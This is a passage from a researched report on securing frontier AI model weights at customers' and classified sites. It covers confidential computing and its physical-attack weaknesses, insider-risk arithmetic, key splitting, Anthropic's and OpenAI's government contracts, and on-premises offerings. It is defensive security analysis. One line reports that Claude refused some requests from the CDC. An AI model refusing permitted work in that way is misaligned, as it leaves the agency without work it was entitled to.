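Finally, confidential computing requires the developer to trust chip makers and a few of its own employees instead of the host's administrators. NVIDIA and either Intel or AMD hold the keys behind every attestation. The employees decide which software counts as approved, and one of them could approve a malicious version. This is still a much smaller group than the administrators of a large classified network, and the developer can supervise its own employees.

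### Is any classified site known to use it?

No classified deployment is publicly known to use confidential computing to protect model weights. Google comes closest. In *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*, Shirodkar (2025) announced that Google's air-gapped product was authorised for US Secret and Top Secret missions and that Gemini was available on it. Shirodkar also quotes an NVIDIA executive praising confidential computing on Google Distributed Cloud, but doesn't say that any classified site has the protection switched on or that authorisation depends on it.

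Venado, the Los Alamos supercomputer that runs OpenAI's o3, probably can't use confidential computing in the form described here. It is built from NVIDIA's Grace Hopper chips, whose CPUs appear to lack an equivalent of Intel's and AMD's confidential virtual machines. Guards, clearances and the laboratory's own access rules most likely protect the copy of o3 there.

A classified host might use confidential computing without announcing it, and a developer could require it in a contract that the public never sees. The technology is on sale and slows well-configured servers only slightly, so a developer could reasonably ask for it in a new Intel or AMD installation. The developer and the host would still have to agree on who controls the key store.

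## Does that protection hold when the host has physical control of the machine?

Confidential computing is much weaker against someone who can open the running server than against an administrator working through software. Intel and AMD don't promise that their chips will withstand the more advanced physical attacks, and in 2025 researchers carried out such attacks with equipment that cost under $1,000. A developer that places weights in a customer's building therefore still depends on the customer to control who touches the machine.

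### Who the chip makers trust with the building

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) sets out the threat model for AMD's confidential virtual machines, meaning the attackers they should withstand and those left to somebody else. AMD distrusts everyone who runs the host's software, including cloud employees with full rights over the hypervisor. It also distrusts technicians who handle the hardware while it is switched off. But it trusts whoever has custody of the running machine not to physically attack the chips or memory. In a commercial cloud, the company that runs the host's software usually has custody of the machines too, so AMD trusts it not to make physical attacks even though it distrusts it as the software operator.

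This makes some sense for a large cloud company, which has a reputation to protect and whose software administrators rarely have a reason to go near a server. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control at Google's data centers. (A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is the protected area that confidential computing creates.) A corrupt administrator elsewhere in the company would have to get past these controls to reach a server.

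A customer's facility removes this separation. The developer asks for confidential computing to avoid relying on the host's staff, but those staff control access to the server room. A classified site's guards may be excellent, but they also answer to the host. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) concludes more generally that users of confidential virtual machines have to trust the physical location.

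NVIDIA's GPU protection has the same dependence, because it needs an Intel or AMD processor to run the confidential virtual machine. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) mentions restricted entry and vetted technicians as ways to secure a data center, but in a customer's building the host chooses the technicians. The paper adds that the highest level of trust takes more than these measures.

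### What the 2025 attacks showed

Researchers disclosed three physical attacks in the autumn of 2025. Two of them, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on servers with older DDR4 memory. Intel lists the SGX feature of its third-generation Xeon processors as affected. SGX protects single programs rather than whole virtual machines.

TEE.fail followed on October 28 and extended the problem to servers with DDR5, the current type of memory. The researchers, most of them from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, broke both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. The attack required physical access to the server and equipment costing less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. The researchers said they had in some cases extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated machines in trusted status (The Hacker News, 2025).

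Whoever holds such a key can forge attestations. The Ritual essay reports that the TEE.fail team forged an Intel attestation containing nonsensical measurements, and that the standard check gave it the highest trust rating. The forgery also undermined NVIDIA's protection, since the team could run unprotected AI software and still pass the GPU's attestation check.

A forged attestation threatens the weights more than a brief look at protected memory does, because a thief could present it to the developer's key service and receive the decryption key. Storage administrators can already copy the encrypted file. The thief could also forge the attestation on a machine outside the host's building, because an ordinary attestation identifies the chip and software but not their location.

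No theft of weights by any of these methods is publicly known. The researchers worked on their own servers and on test systems, several of which belonged to blockchain projects. Their results show that the protection can fail, but not how often anyone tries to break it.

### The makers' responses, and the hardware since

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors are affected, and says Intel still considers such attacks out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix for the same reason. NVIDIA also acknowledged the findings, according to CyberInsider. The Ritual essay says this flaw will last as long as the hardware does, unlike the many security flaws that a firmware update can repair.

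Newer documents show only modest change. In a technical paper revised in April, Intel (2026) rates the secrecy of protected memory against physical attack as "partial", even in the stronger of its two modes. That mode adds some protection against altered data, but neither mode stops a physical attacker from restoring old data. Someone who sees the encrypted memory only once, for example after a restart, should learn little, but Intel doesn't extend that assurance to someone who can keep observing a running machine.

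AMD has done slightly more than its policy requires. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announces firmware fixes, released from December 2025, for a different flaw that needs physical access, even though the company considers that flaw outside its threat model. Asad and colleagues also describe a new memory check at startup. Its result appears in the attestation, so a developer can refuse the key to a machine that hasn't run the check. But the check addresses an earlier family of attacks, not TEE.fail.

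Stronger memory encryption is possible. According to *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), Intel's SGX for consumer computers resisted this kind of attack, but Intel discontinued it, partly because of its effect on performance. SGX also had to protect far less memory than a server's confidential virtual machines use. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

NVIDIA says each rack of its newest generation, Rubin, combines 72 GPUs with 36 of its own Vera processors in a single protected area, so the system no longer has to rely on Intel or AMD processors. The company's product page doesn't discuss physical attacks, and there appears to be no public test of whether Rubin withstands one. Hosts keep servers for years, so many installations will still use affected hardware even if a better design arrives soon.

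### Which insiders can still get the weights?

| Insider | Powers | Does confidential computing stop them? |
|---|---|---|
| Remote administrator | Controls the host's software and storage | Yes, unless the protection has a software or firmware flaw |
| Technician alone with the server | Can open the running machine | Often, if the technician has no privileged software access |
| Technician and administrator together | Both of the above | Not reliably on affected hardware |
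| Host institution | Also controls the guards, cameras and schedule | Not reliably on affected hardware |

The remote administrator's row needs a caveat because Tom's Hardware reported on a 2026 attack against AMD's protection that required no physical access and could also forge attestations. Such flaws are easier to manage than a weakness in the memory hardware because updates can generally fix them.

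A technician who can open the server may still lack the privileged software access that some physical attacks require. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* describes an attacker who needs both that access and access to the motherboard. According to an account of TEE.fail that Schneier (2025) quotes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, that attack also requires compromising the core of the operating system. A host can make such attacks harder by giving the two kinds of access to different people. The separation disappears in a small IT department where one person does both jobs, and it is weaker if technicians can use the server's management controller to change what it loads at startup. An unsupervised night shift like Teixeira's would also give someone with both kinds of access time to carry out an attack.

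To illustrate how much separating the jobs could help, suppose that 30 people have administrator rights, 5 technicians can open the server, and each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of being willing to steal the weights. A single corrupt administrator could steal them from an unprotected server, and the chance of having at least one is about 3% per year. If a theft requires one corrupt person from each group, the chance of having both is about 0.015%. If three people belong to both groups, it rises to about 0.3%.

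The lowest figure is too optimistic because it treats the two groups as independent. A foreign intelligence service that has recruited an administrator can then try to recruit a technician, and colleagues can persuade each other. Still, recruiting a second person takes time and adds the risk that someone the service approaches will report the offer.

Separating jobs does not protect against the host institution itself, which can order an administrator and a technician to cooperate, send the guards elsewhere and give them weeks to do the work. Most hosts have little reason to do this because they can already use the model, but they have more reason if the developer is about to withdraw permission and they want to keep running it. A government may also order the host to act. The Ritual essay warns that a government could secretly compel a cloud company to help and forbid it to tell the customer.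 Its example, the US national security letter, covers only certain records, so obtaining weights would require a different kind of order.

### Tying attestation to a known machine or place

Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, proposed adding location to attestation. Their design links the processor's attestation to a statement from a separate security module that the data center's owner vouches for. If both come from the same machine, a remote checker knows that the software is running in that owner's data center, such as one of Google's. They built a working version on Intel servers in Google's cloud.

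The design relies on the assumption that the data center is a disinterested third party that would lose far more in reputation than it could gain from an attack. That is reasonable when a bank rents servers from Google. But when the bank runs the model in its own building, it owns the data center, so the extra signature comes from the same party that the design is meant to guard against.

A separate group, the Proof of Cloud Alliance, relies on outsiders instead. Its members record which processor is at which site in a shared register, using human witnesses and, according to Sakurai, measures such as tamper-evident radio beacons. A majority must approve each new entry. The Ritual essay reported that only the human witnesses were operating and that checking processors one by one doesn't scale. Scale is a smaller problem for frontier weights, since a developer might need to check only a few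 dozen servers. The witnesses can confirm where a machine was on the day they visited, but knowing what has happened to it since requires continuous monitoring.

Sakurai's TEE Anchor is simpler. Every processor has a unique number that a checker can get from the processor's attestation or the maker's certificates. An organisation signs a certificate for each machine it manages, and the checker accepts only machines with a matching certificate. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel systems in Sakurai's tests. Intel now ships a similar feature called Platform Ownership Endorsements, and AMD offers an equivalent meant for cloud companies.

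A developer could adapt this by signing the certificates itself. Its engineers would record each server's processor number at installation, and the key service would refuse every other machine. A forged attestation from a server outside the facility would then fail, because the chip maker's certificate ties a stolen attestation key to the processor it came from. This measure is cheap and blocks the version of the attack that leaves the fewest traces at the host.

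The protection doesn't cover on-site attacks on an approved machine. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines and leaves the organisation to protect those machines. The developer could revoke a certificate after suspicious activity, but at an air-gapped site this would be as slow as any other revocation.

### Seals, cameras and escorts

The developer must therefore try to guard a machine in somebody else's building. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency puts seals and cameras in facilities it doesn't control, to detect any diversion of nuclear material. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras. The cameras couldn't prevent this, but the agency knew at once that it had lost their coverage. A developer could likewise treat the loss of a camera feed as a reason to stop renewing the host's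 access to the key.

A tamper-evident seal shows that someone has opened the server, but only if an inspector checks it. If inspections happen every three months, a thief may have had the weights for almost that long before an inspector finds the broken seal. Seals also have to allow for repairs. In many servers, drives slide out at the front, so a technician can replace one without disturbing a seal on the lid, but replacing a faulty memory module means opening the case. The developer would need to approve that repair and reseal the machine afterwards, because otherwise the host could explain a broken seal as the result of routine maintenance.

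Cameras can shorten the delay if the developer controls them and receives the footage live. A bank might agree to that, but a classified site is unlikely to let an outside company film its server room, and an air gap rules out a live connection. The site could store the recordings for a cleared developer employee to review, which would help an investigation but come too late to interrupt a theft.

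An enclosure that reacts to being opened offers more protection. Banks keep encryption keys in hardware security modules, some of which erase their secrets when somebody breaks in. A server could similarly cut its own power when opened, as Cirrascale claims its Gemini machines do, and the readable weights in memory would be lost. A thief would have to defeat the sensors before attacking the memory. RAND called for such hardware at SL5. But a server with eight GPUs needs a lot of cooling and regular maintenance, so it is much harder to enclose than a small key-storage device. False alarms would also take the model offline.

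Two-person entry is the easiest of these measures to adopt, but it depends on the second person being honest and understanding what the first is doing. Replacing a memory module is ordinary maintenance, and a guard may not be able to tell an approved part from an unauthorised device. An engineer from another team could compare each part with an approved list and check the open machine before anyone closes it. If the concern is the host as a whole, an engineer from the developer would be a better choice.

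### Does confidential computing fail where it matters most?

Schneier, a security researcher, rejects the makers' defence that physical attacks are out of scope. He writes that physical access is "exactly the threat model" that secure enclaves should address. His objection is strong for on-premises weights, because a developer needs special hardware to protect its model from the host only if it doesn't fully trust the host, and that host has physical control of the machine.

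Asad and colleagues argue instead that the new attacks confirm the makers were right to put physical attacks outside the threat model. That is a fair description of what AMD promised, but it offers little reassurance to a developer whose weights are in a distrusted host's building.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's confidential computing before moving to Apple in 2025, as calling it a bad idea to use the technology to avoid trusting the host at all. Glaze said its real purpose is to make compelled disclosure of customers' data too expensive. Glaze also thought cloud companies would not order staff to steal data, because one whistleblower could destroy the business. That deterrent is weaker for a bank or a military command, which doesn't depend on hosting other people's data for its income.

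On an unprotected server, a storage administrator can steal the weights without leaving their desk. With confidential computing, the administrator would need to get equipment into the server room and work on a live machine, probably with an accomplice. The Ritual essay calls such an attack "loud" because a guard or colleague might notice it at several steps. It also warns that the attack is cheap and fast once somebody has access, so even a short gap in supervision could be enough.

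Confidential computing is therefore well worth using against individual insiders, but it doesn't justify sending weights to an institution that the developer expects to cheat. Its benefit also depends on the site's physical security. Classified sites, which aren't known to use the technology for weights, have the guards and entry controls to catch a physical attack. The companies that can buy it today for their own premises may have little more than a badge reader on the server room door.

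## Should the developer's cleared engineers or the host's staff run the model?

Neither group should run it alone, because anyone who has both readable weights and a way to get them out of the building can steal them. Confidential computing can hide the weights from most host administrators, but somebody still has to approve the software, repair the machines and control the server room. Most of the public evidence about who does these jobs comes from a contract dispute and a cloud maintenance scandal. Neither involved stolen weights, so the claims about theft below are inferences.

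### Three ways to divide the work

The developer's cleared employees can operate the model inside the host's facility, installing new versions and fixing faults, while the host supplies the building, power and guards. Alternatively, the developer can deliver the weights and leave everything else to the host's staff. In a third arrangement, a cloud company's cleared staff run the servers, the agency's staff use the model through accounts, and the developer supplies the model and perhaps the filters around it.

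| Who operates the model | Who holds administrator rights | Who can reach the weights on an unprotected server | Who watches whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's cleared employees | The developer's engineers | Those engineers, and host technicians who can open the machines | The host's security staff watch the engineers |
| Host's staff | Host administrators | Host administrators and technicians | The host watches its own people |
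| Cloud company | The cloud company's staff | The cloud company's staff | The cloud company watches its own people, and the agency audits the company |

The developer sees very little in the last two rows. Anthropic's work for the Defense Department is the best-documented example, because a lawsuit put the details on record. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department has used a special version of Claude through partner companies' platforms since March 2025. Anthropic only supplies the model and can't access, alter or shut down a deployed copy, or see what the department asks. A monitoring tool gives each question a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores either.

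Most of these facts come from a sworn statement by Anthropic's head of public sector work, which the government did not rebut. Anthropic offered them to show that it couldn't sabotage a military operation. They also suggest that Anthropic couldn't detect on its own whether an administrator was copying Claude's weights.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War

OpenAI announced its own classified agreement on February 28, 2026. It described a cloud-only deployment with a "safety stack" that OpenAI runs itself, including classifiers (programs that separate allowed requests from forbidden ones). It also promised that cleared engineers would help the government and that cleared safety researchers would be "in the loop".

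OpenAI presents these arrangements as a way to enforce its limits on use, which rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. It keeps its models off edge devices, meaning computers out in the field, because models running there could end up powering autonomous weapons. This rule also helps prevent theft, since someone who captures a vehicle can't extract weights that aren't stored on it, but OpenAI doesn't make that argument.

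The safety stack does little to stop an administrator from stealing the weights, because classifiers examine requests to the model and copying the weights from storage doesn't involve one. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms, but that would not recover a stolen copy. The announcement doesn't identify who administers the servers or who can read the weights. "Cloud-only" suggests that a cloud company's staff administer the servers, in which case OpenAI's engineers work alongside the people with access rather than replacing them.

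One term does limit how many places hold a copy. OpenAI said in a March 2 update that the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement.

### What the released contracts add

In September 2026 The Intercept published contract papers that describe the engineers' jobs in slightly more detail. Under an amendment dated February 27, OpenAI's embedded engineers help government employees set up and use the AI system. The company can send them to "warfighting support settings" such as combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations.

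Those are mostly places where people use a model, which may not be where the servers are. The published duties sound more like customer support than system administration. An engineer at a headquarters who helps officers write better prompts cannot see what a storage administrator is doing in a data center hundreds of miles away.

The amendment also has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. It may deal with access to the weights, or only with how the military uses the model. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements.

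The government also disputes whether one of the released documents is final. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a contract version labelled P00003 calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document that both sides signed on February 6 indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the released document was the signed contract. Hours later, after Biddle's outlet contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to look into it.

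OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it rejected the wording. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. The disagreement is about refusals rather than engineers or weights. But if the government isn't sure which version it signed, outsiders should be careful about assuming that anyone follows a given clause in these papers.

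### Why the government fears the developer's influence

Developers worry that the host's staff will take their model, but the government's concern is that a developer will interfere with a model the military depends on. The government's concern became a legal question after Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On March 3, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

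According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Under Secretary Emil Michael's reasons for the decision included Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights" and a report that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Anthropic suggested that this report reflected a misunderstanding.

On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold one of the designations. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from performing national security functions. The law covers the risk that a person will "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function, and the majority held that no bad motive is necessary.

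Anthropic answered that it has no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department can't stay on an old version forever. The majority is right on the narrow technical point that training influences what the next model does, and testers can miss a behaviour that appears only in rare conditions.

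But that is true of every developer. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. In a March 17 declaration for the government, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation, but a week later he discussed only the risk from updates. The court noted that cloud providers and the department test each new Claude model without Anthropic's supervision before anyone uses it operationally.

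Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the department may choose its own contractors. The company objects that the department used a law meant for hostile saboteurs against an American firm over its public statements and negotiating position. At the May hearing, its lawyer said the government could decline to buy the model, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

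Judge Karen Henderson agreed with much of this in her dissent. She read "manipulate", in light of nearby words such as "sabotage", to mean intentionally subversive acts carried out by deception. A contractor that openly enforces the restrictions in its contract is not doing that. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

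The ruling may not last. In August the California court set aside the parallel designation, which rests on a narrower law about sabotage by an "adversary". On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it had lost. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports the company's argument that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) expected the court to agree to a rehearing, partly because it has reversed similar rulings since 2018.

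The decision makes it riskier for a developer to ask for control over its weights. A developer that can withhold a decryption key can protect the weights from a dishonest host, but it can also deny the host the model. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, reports that the majority took "deny" to mean only declining to grant or allow something. Anthropic lost even though it had no live control over Claude. A developer whose engineers hold the administrator rights or the keys would have much more power to interrupt the service, so it could be in a weaker legal position unless the government had agreed to the arrangement in advance.

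### Supervisors who couldn't judge the work

Whichever side runs the model, the other will want to supervise, but Microsoft's "digital escorts" show how little supervision can achieve. In 2025 ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China to maintain Defense Department computer systems for nearly a decade. The escorts, US citizens with security clearances, supervised the engineers' work and were supposed to prevent spying and sabotage.

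The escorts had the clearances, but ProPublica found that many lacked the technical expertise to police engineers who knew far more than they did. Such an escort can check whether an engineer is working on an approved task, but not whether the commands do what the engineer says. Having a cleared person watch every session therefore gave little assurance that the sessions were harmless.

Microsoft said escorts received specific training on protecting data and preventing harm. Insight Global, a contractor that supplied some of them, said it tested candidates' technical abilities in interviews, ProPublica reported. Microsoft also said it had told the government about the escorts, but former defense and intelligence officials had never heard of them. A security plan that Microsoft submitted to the department did not mention foreign engineers, according to ProPublica.

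The department reacted quickly once the practice became public. In August 2025 Hegseth announced an investigation into Microsoft's China-based employees and ordered an outside audit of the escort programme. According to ProPublica, he wanted to know whether the engineers had "put anything in the code that we didn't know about". In September the department banned cloud vendors from using China-based staff on its systems and required a digital record of maintenance by other foreign engineers.

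The ban removes the engineers who worried the department most, and a specialist can examine the record afterwards, but neither measure helps an escort recognise a harmful command before it runs. The case is evidence of weak supervision, though nobody has reported that the engineers stole anything.

The same weakness could appear on a server that holds weights. A cleared guard watching an OpenAI engineer type commands would be in the same position as the escorts, as would an AI engineer watching a storage administrator reorganise an unfamiliar backup system. To address this, a specialist could approve a list of routine commands in advance, so that the person in the room only has to compare the screen with the list. Any other command would wait for someone who understands it.

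### Are the developer's engineers safer?

The main argument for using the developer's engineers is that they have stronger incentives to protect the weights. They know what the weights are worth, and many own shares that would lose value after a leak. Their employer owns the weights and can question them, read their logs and dismiss them. To a host administrator, the weights may be one file among thousands, which makes careless handling more likely.

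The engineers' knowledge also makes them more dangerous. They understand how to run the model, which files belong together and how to retrain it to stop refusing requests. An engineer could probably tamper with the weights more subtly than a host administrator could. If the October charges against an OpenAI engineer are true, they also show that working for the developer doesn't guarantee loyalty.

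Cleared people are also scarce. No developer publishes how many of its staff hold clearances. Anthropic received its Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, and individual engineers need personal clearances as well. A small cleared team is easier to supervise, but its members are hard to replace. A company may be reluctant to remove an engineer it has doubts about if that would leave a military site with nobody to run the model.

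The number of people with access may matter more than how trustworthy each side's staff are. In the earlier invented example, each of the host's 30 administrators has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of being willing to steal the weights. If six engineers ran the model instead and each had the same chance, the expected number of people willing to steal the weights would be one-fifth as high.

| Who can reach the weights | Yearly chance that at least one is willing to steal |
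|---|---|
| 30 host administrators | 3.0% |
| 6 developer engineers instead | 0.6% |
| 30 host administrators and 6 developer engineers | 3.5% |

Replacing the 30 administrators with six engineers lowers the risk of theft unless each engineer is about five times as likely to steal the weights as each administrator. But adding engineers raises the risk if the administrators keep their access, and OpenAI has not said that anyone will lose access. The engineers may still help by noticing bad practice if they can see the servers.

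### A split in which neither side can copy the weights alone

A safer arrangement divides what a thief would need between the developer and the host. A classified site could run the model on servers with confidential computing, so that the weights are readable only inside a sealed virtual machine.

1. The host controls the building, the network and every drive. Its storage holds only an encrypted copy of the weights.
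2. The developer decides which software may receive the decryption key, using the signed list described earlier.
3. The developer's on-site engineers can repair the software that runs the model. They can't open a server, connect a drive or send a file off the network.
4. New software needs two signatures. The developer signs it, and the host inspects and tests it before signing too.

A corrupt host administrator who copies the weights file gets encrypted data. A corrupt engineer could write a program that saves the readable weights to a disk, but the host would have to sign the program, and the engineer would then need someone to carry the disk out. Theft therefore requires a person from each side, unless the host's staff exploit a software flaw or physically break the hardware protection.

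The second signature also addresses part of the government's complaint, because the developer can't change anything on the site without the host's agreement. It doesn't protect against a model that was secretly trained to misbehave, since a trillion weights are much harder for the host to inspect than a program. The host's signature also does little good if the signer can't read the code, which would repeat the mistake made with the digital escorts.

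Older machines without confidential virtual machines need a weaker version, in which the two sides split the key. The developer picks a random string of bits as long as the key and keeps it as its share. The host's share has a 1 wherever the key and the developer's share differ, and a 0 wherever they match. For example, with four bits instead of the usual 256, if the key is 1011 and the developer's share is 0110, the host's share is 1101. Comparing the two shares in the same way gives back the key, but someone with only one share learns nothing about the key, because every possible key remains equally likely.

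That protects the file in storage and in backups, but not in memory once the model is running. The site therefore also has to prevent any one person from opening an administrator session on those servers, for instance by giving each side half of the login. This depends on two people paying attention, while the version with sealed hardware depends mainly on the chips.

### When something breaks at night

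The drawback of the split is that some repairs need both the developer and the host, though most common faults shouldn't. After a power cut, the host can restart the servers, and the key store can release the key automatically if the software hasn't changed. The host can also replace a failed drive without the developer. But if the program inside the sealed machine keeps crashing, the host's night shift can't look inside to find out why.

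Someone with a clearance usually has to come to the site to fix problems, because the developer's engineers can't connect to a classified network from outside. The site can't email error logs to the developer's specialists either, since the logs may contain classified prompts and responses.

Suppose 12 faults a year need a developer's engineer and happen at random times. Office hours cover 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so about nine of the 12 faults fall outside them. Half of those happen on the four nights between working days, with an average wait of 8 hours until morning. The other half happen between Friday evening and Monday morning, with an average wait of 32 hours. The average wait for all faults outside office hours is therefore 20 hours.

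| Cover by the developer's engineers | Time the model is down each year while waiting for one |
|---|---|
| Office hours only | About 183 hours |
| On call, arriving within two hours | About 18 hours |
| Always on site | None |

Keeping one engineer on site at all times takes about five people, including cover for leave and sickness. Each developer would need 50 cleared engineers for ten sites, and some may not have that many. On-call cover is much cheaper, particularly if one team serves several sites near each other. For most office work, 18 hours a year is tolerable, but a command that uses the model during operations might not accept it.

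In an emergency, the host should be able to go back to the last version that both sides signed, excluding versions with known security flaws. This restores service without showing anyone the weights. It is a better rule than an emergency password that lets the host's staff into the sealed machine. The password would undo the split of control between developer and host at the time of day with the fewest witnesses, and a thief could cause a fault on purpose to use it. A site can also keep a second company's model ready, since the Pentagon now has agreements with several companies.

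No on-site engineer can fix a failure in the model itself overnight, so the only quick remedy is to switch to a standby model. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government on a solution.

The host will also want a guarantee that the developer can't use an outage as leverage. Michael complained that Anthropic had expected officials to call the company "in real time" for permission to go beyond its usage limits. A commander may see little difference between that and waiting at night for an engineer who holds half of the login credentials. The contract should set response times and let the host restart an approved version without asking. It should require the developer's consent only for changing the software or making a readable copy of the weights.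 The developer would then give up the power to switch the model off at once but keep the control that matters most for preventing theft.

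## What protects weights in companies without security clearances?

When a company runs a frontier model on its own premises, technical limits set by the supplier provide most of the protection for the weights, because the company's staff hold no clearances and the law restricts what an employer may ask about them. In some installations, the company's IT staff have no administrator rights over the servers. In others they do, and the weights then depend on hardware protection, a contract and an ordinary background check. No theft of current frontier weights from a company's premises is publicly known, so the evidence below on corporate insiders applies to weights by analogy.

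### Which closed models can a company run on its own premises?

In 2025 Google was the only company offering a proprietary frontier model to run on customers' premises. TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* called Gemini the first such model and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic did not support this for their latest models. Chirag Dekate, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told CIO Dive it was unclear whether either company had an incentive to do the same.

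Both have since changed course. On December 2, 2026, Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announced that Claude was available on customers' premises for the first time. It runs in AWS AI Factories, clusters that Amazon's cloud business installs and operates in a customer's data center. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) and Boero's *Pour la première fois, Claude d'Anthropic peut tourner dans le data center* (2026) report that OpenAI's models are becoming available the same way.

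| Developer | Sold through | Who operates the machines | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Google Distributed Cloud | The customer, or a hosting firm | Gemini, mainly documented for the smaller Flash models |
| Anthropic | AWS AI Factories | AWS | Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku; Fable in some places |
| OpenAI | AWS AI Factories | AWS | Varies by location |
| SpaceXAI | Dell | Unclear | Grok |

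None of the three best-known developers still refuses outright to let its weights run in customer facilities, but they limit what they send. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available line, is offered only in a limited number of regions.

Some AI products reported as coming to customers' premises keep their weights in the developer's cloud. In May 2026 ServeTheHome listed OpenAI among the developers bringing frontier models to customers' premises through Dell. OpenAI said only that it and Dell would explore how Codex, its coding agent, could connect to a customer's Dell systems. A model can read files in a customer's building while its weights stay in OpenAI's cloud. The Grok product looks more like a delivery of weights, since Techzine's *Dell announces AI Factory expansions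 at Dell Technologies World* describes it as a fully on-premises assistant.

Amazon says Anthropic agreed to make Claude available locally partly because of Amazon's new Nitro v7 hardware, which isolates customers' work from Amazon's own operators (Сизов, 2026, *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально*). The article also suggests that Anthropic had a commercial reason, because companies that can't send data out have been adopting open-weight models and Anthropic had nothing to sell them.

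### The buyers

Most buyers have secrets of their own or a regulator that restricts where data may go. Amazon names the Turkish bank Akbank, the Brazilian legal technology company Forlex and the oil company Petrobras. For Gemini, *Private AI Just Got a Lot More Powerful* (LaPan, 2026) lists public agencies, defense contractors, healthcare organisations and financial firms. Palmer quotes the chief executive of Samsung SDS on running Gemini for manufacturing.

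It is less clear how many customers are running a closed model. Amazon says its three customers are "looking to" bring Claude on-premises, while Wheatley writes that Akbank already uses it. AWS estimates that installation takes three to six months once the building is ready, so a new customer with a finished data center on December 2 would normally wait until at least March 2027.

Demand for local AI is high, according to companies that sell it. NVIDIA cites a Dell survey in which 88% of respondents ran at least one AI workload on their premises. That figure doesn't separate closed frontier models from open-weight ones or from small programs not worth stealing.

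### Who can get to the machine

In the AI Factories, the customer provides the building and power, but only AWS personnel may operate the equipment. The customer's administrators decide which accounts can use the models, much as they would with a cloud service. AWS says that even its own staff cannot log in to the main servers or read their memory.

If the system works as described, nobody in the customer's IT department can copy the weights by logging in. But the description is the supplier's own, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude on-premises*, found no independent test of the claim that operators have no access. Amazon also presents the system mainly as a protection for the customer's data. It says that AWS meets Anthropic's security requirements, but the companies don't appear to have published them.

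With the connected version of Gemini, the customer buys the server, and the customer's staff run everything around the sealed virtual machines. This involves more people, who may work for several employers.

| Person | Usual employer | Access | Usual screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT administrator | The customer | Network, storage and server management, unless the supplier keeps these | One check before hiring |
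| Outsourced administrator | An IT services firm, sometimes abroad | The same, often remotely and for several clients | Whatever the services contract requires |
| Data center technician | A hosting or co-location firm | The room, the power and sometimes the open server | The hosting firm's own check |
| Repair technician | The server maker or its subcontractor | Parts, including failed drives | The employer's check; an escort on site |
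| Supplier's engineer | AWS or Google | Installation and updates | The supplier's own process |

A customer can add the third row without recognizing it as a risk. AWS allows its AI Factories to run in space that a customer leases from a co-location provider, which rents out room in a shared data center. Gemini can also run in Cirrascale's data centers, according to StorageNewsletter's *Cirrascale Expands Model Offerings to Include Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud* (2026). The premises may then belong to a company whose staff neither the customer nor the developer has met.

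### What may an employer check?

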